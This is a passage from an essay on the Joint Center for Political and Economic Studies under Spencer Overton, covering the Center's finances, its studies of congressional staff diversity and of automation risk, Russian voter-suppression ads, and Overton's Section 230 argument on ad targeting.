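At the end of 2013, the Center on paper still had $2.9 million more than it owed. Over the next year it cleared most of its debts, but its total assets fell from $5.1 million to $0.4 million. In 2015 it spent only $44,000 on staff wages, so it had nearly closed. Overton kept costs down partly by taking no pay from the Center in most years before 2020.

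Most of the $11 million arrived much later. Net assets rose by $9.6 million in 2020 and 2021, when many foundations and companies increased their giving to Black organizations after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. The Hewlett Foundation's *Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies* (2017) records a 2017 grant to the Center of $100,000 for 26 months. In November 2020, the foundation gave it $925,000 for 24 months. Overton could not have planned for this increase in giving, but the Center would have received none of it if it had closed in 2014.

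The recovery has lasted so far. The Center ran deficits of about $100,000 in 2023, the year Overton left, and $590,000 in 2024, but its reserves easily covered both.

The Joint Center came back as a different kind of organization. Overton's CV lists its main subjects as technology, economic policy, the future of work and the diversity of political appointees, and does not mention the old count of Black elected officials. When the Joint Center (2022) announced Overton's departure, it quoted its chairman, Paul Thornell, calling Overton "effectively" the founder of a new organization. Thornell meant this as praise, but it also suggests that the research Bositis wanted to save had not been the priority.

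### Congressional staff and automation

The Center returned to Black political representation, this time among senior congressional staff. For *Racial Diversity Among Top House Staff* (2018), Overton and three co-authors counted chiefs of staff, legislative directors and communications directors in members' Washington offices, along with senior aides to party leaders and the staff directors of committees. People of color made up 38% of the US population but held 13.7% of these jobs.

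The national population is a demanding comparison, because these posts usually go to college graduates with political experience. But many people get that experience in entry-level jobs on Capitol Hill, so a fairer comparison, limited to people with those qualifications, might still reflect earlier exclusion.

The House opened an Office of Diversity and Inclusion in 2019, and by 2022 the share had risen to 18%, according to the Center's follow-up study. Some of that increase may have come from the election of more members of color, who tend to hire more diverse staff. Congress closed the diversity office in 2024.

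*The Impact of Automation on Black Jobs* (2017) was part of a wider project on the future of work. The Center found that year that 27% of Black workers and 24% of white workers were in 30 large occupations at high risk of automation, such as cashiers and cooks. Its research relied on *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford asked machine learning researchers which of 70 occupations computers could take over. Frey and Osborne used the answers to train a model that scored 702 occupations, and concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk.

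That number was always shaky. Frey and Osborne estimated what would become technically possible over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two, and they scored whole occupations. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked instead at the tasks individual workers did and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. A gap of three percentage points between Black and white workers is also small compared with this uncertainty.

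Generative AI has since changed which jobs look vulnerable. Frey and Osborne had expected low-paid work to be at greatest risk, but in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues found that language models could affect better-paid jobs more. Black workers are underrepresented in software development, one of the most exposed fields, but overrepresented in customer service, which is also exposed. The Center's 2017 list of jobs is now a poor guide to how automation would affect different groups, though the Center was right to raise the question.

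### Disinformation and the Section 230 debate

Overton brought the Joint Center into the Partnership on AI, a group of technology companies and nonprofits, in 2018. The Partnership on AI's *Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies* confirms the membership but does not describe what the Center achieved through it. His work on social media is better documented.

Overton testified in June 2020 at a House hearing on online disinformation, and that October at another on misinformation in the coming election. His main example was the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that posed as Black activists on social media in 2016 and encouraged Black Americans not to vote. He cited research showing that Black audiences, about 13% of the population, received 38% of the agency's ads aimed at Americans. The Senate Intelligence Committee had also found that the agency targeted African Americans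 more than any other group.

It is much less certain that the messages kept people from voting. Black turnout fell by about seven percentage points between 2012 and 2016, but Obama was no longer on the ballot. In a 2023 study in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 70% of exposure to Russian accounts. They found no measurable effect on voting behavior, but they did not study Facebook or Instagram, where the agency did much of its work aimed at Black users.

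Overton's proposed remedy depended on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. If someone defames you on Facebook, you can sue that person but usually not Facebook. The law also protects platforms that remove posts in good faith, and it overrides conflicting state laws.

Overton wanted platforms to keep their legal protection for removing posts. In September 2020 he opposed a Trump administration request that the Federal Communications Commission reinterpret the law, arguing that platforms should stay free to take down hate and deceptive information about voting. The commission never adopted the change.

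In *State Power to Regulate Social Media Companies to Prevent Voter Suppression* (2020), Overton argued that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act need not protect a platform's own decisions about who sees an ad. He began with the law's text, which protects a platform only from liability for information that "another" party provides. Under the law, anyone who helps develop the information, even in part, counts as a provider.

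The next step comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website had required people looking for a room to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect this, because a site helps to develop content when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. (Roommates.com eventually won the case because housing discrimination law did not cover the choice of a roommate.)

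Overton applied this reasoning to ad targeting. The choice of audience can make an ad unlawful. An employer may advertise a job, for example, but may not show the ad only to men. If a state banned the targeting of voter suppression ads by race, a platform that used its data to steer those ads toward Black users would be contributing to what made them unlawful. Section 230 would then not protect the platform, and the state could enforce its ban.

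Advertisers choose the audience for an ad, but the platform decides which people within that audience see it, which weakens the defense that platforms only supply neutral tools. Muhammad Ali and colleagues tested the platform's role in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019) by buying job ads on Facebook with identical targeting. Facebook showed ads for taxi jobs to an audience that was about 75% Black, and ads for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female.

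A harder objection is that every platform sorts what its users see. If sorting counts as developing content, Section 230 may protect platforms very little. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected claims that Facebook was liable for recommending posts by Hamas because arranging other people's content is part of publishing it. Overton's theory partly avoids this objection because it applies only where the targeting itself is unlawful.

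The First Amendment limits his proposal more. The Supreme Court has said that states may ban messages meant to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures, such as messages giving a false election date. But many of the Russian messages urged Black voters to stay home because neither candidate deserved their support. Americans have a right to say that, and a state would struggle to punish a platform for carrying it.

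Courts have since accepted similar reasoning in some discrimination cases. In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), a federal appeals court allowed a suit over housing ads to proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Facebook's targeting tools made it a co-developer of the content. A California appeals court reached a similar result that year in *Liapes v. Facebook*, a suit over insurance ads that the plaintiff said Facebook kept from women and older people. Both rulings came before anyone had proved discrimination, and both relied on existing bans on discrimination in those markets. Overton's plan would usually require a state to first pass a comparable law for voting.

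Courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers recommendations more generally. The Supreme Court avoided the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and so fell outside Section 230. In 2025 another appeals court ruled for Facebook in *M.P. v. Meta*. The plaintiff, whose father died in the 2015 attack on a Black church in Charleston, alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the gunman.

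Overton returned to the law in *The Implications of Section 230 for Black Communities* (2024), written with Catherine Powell of Fordham University. They weighed what Black users might lose as well as gain from reform. Without the law's protection from liability, a platform might take down a post accusing a police officer of brutality rather than risk a lawsuit, even if the accusation were true.
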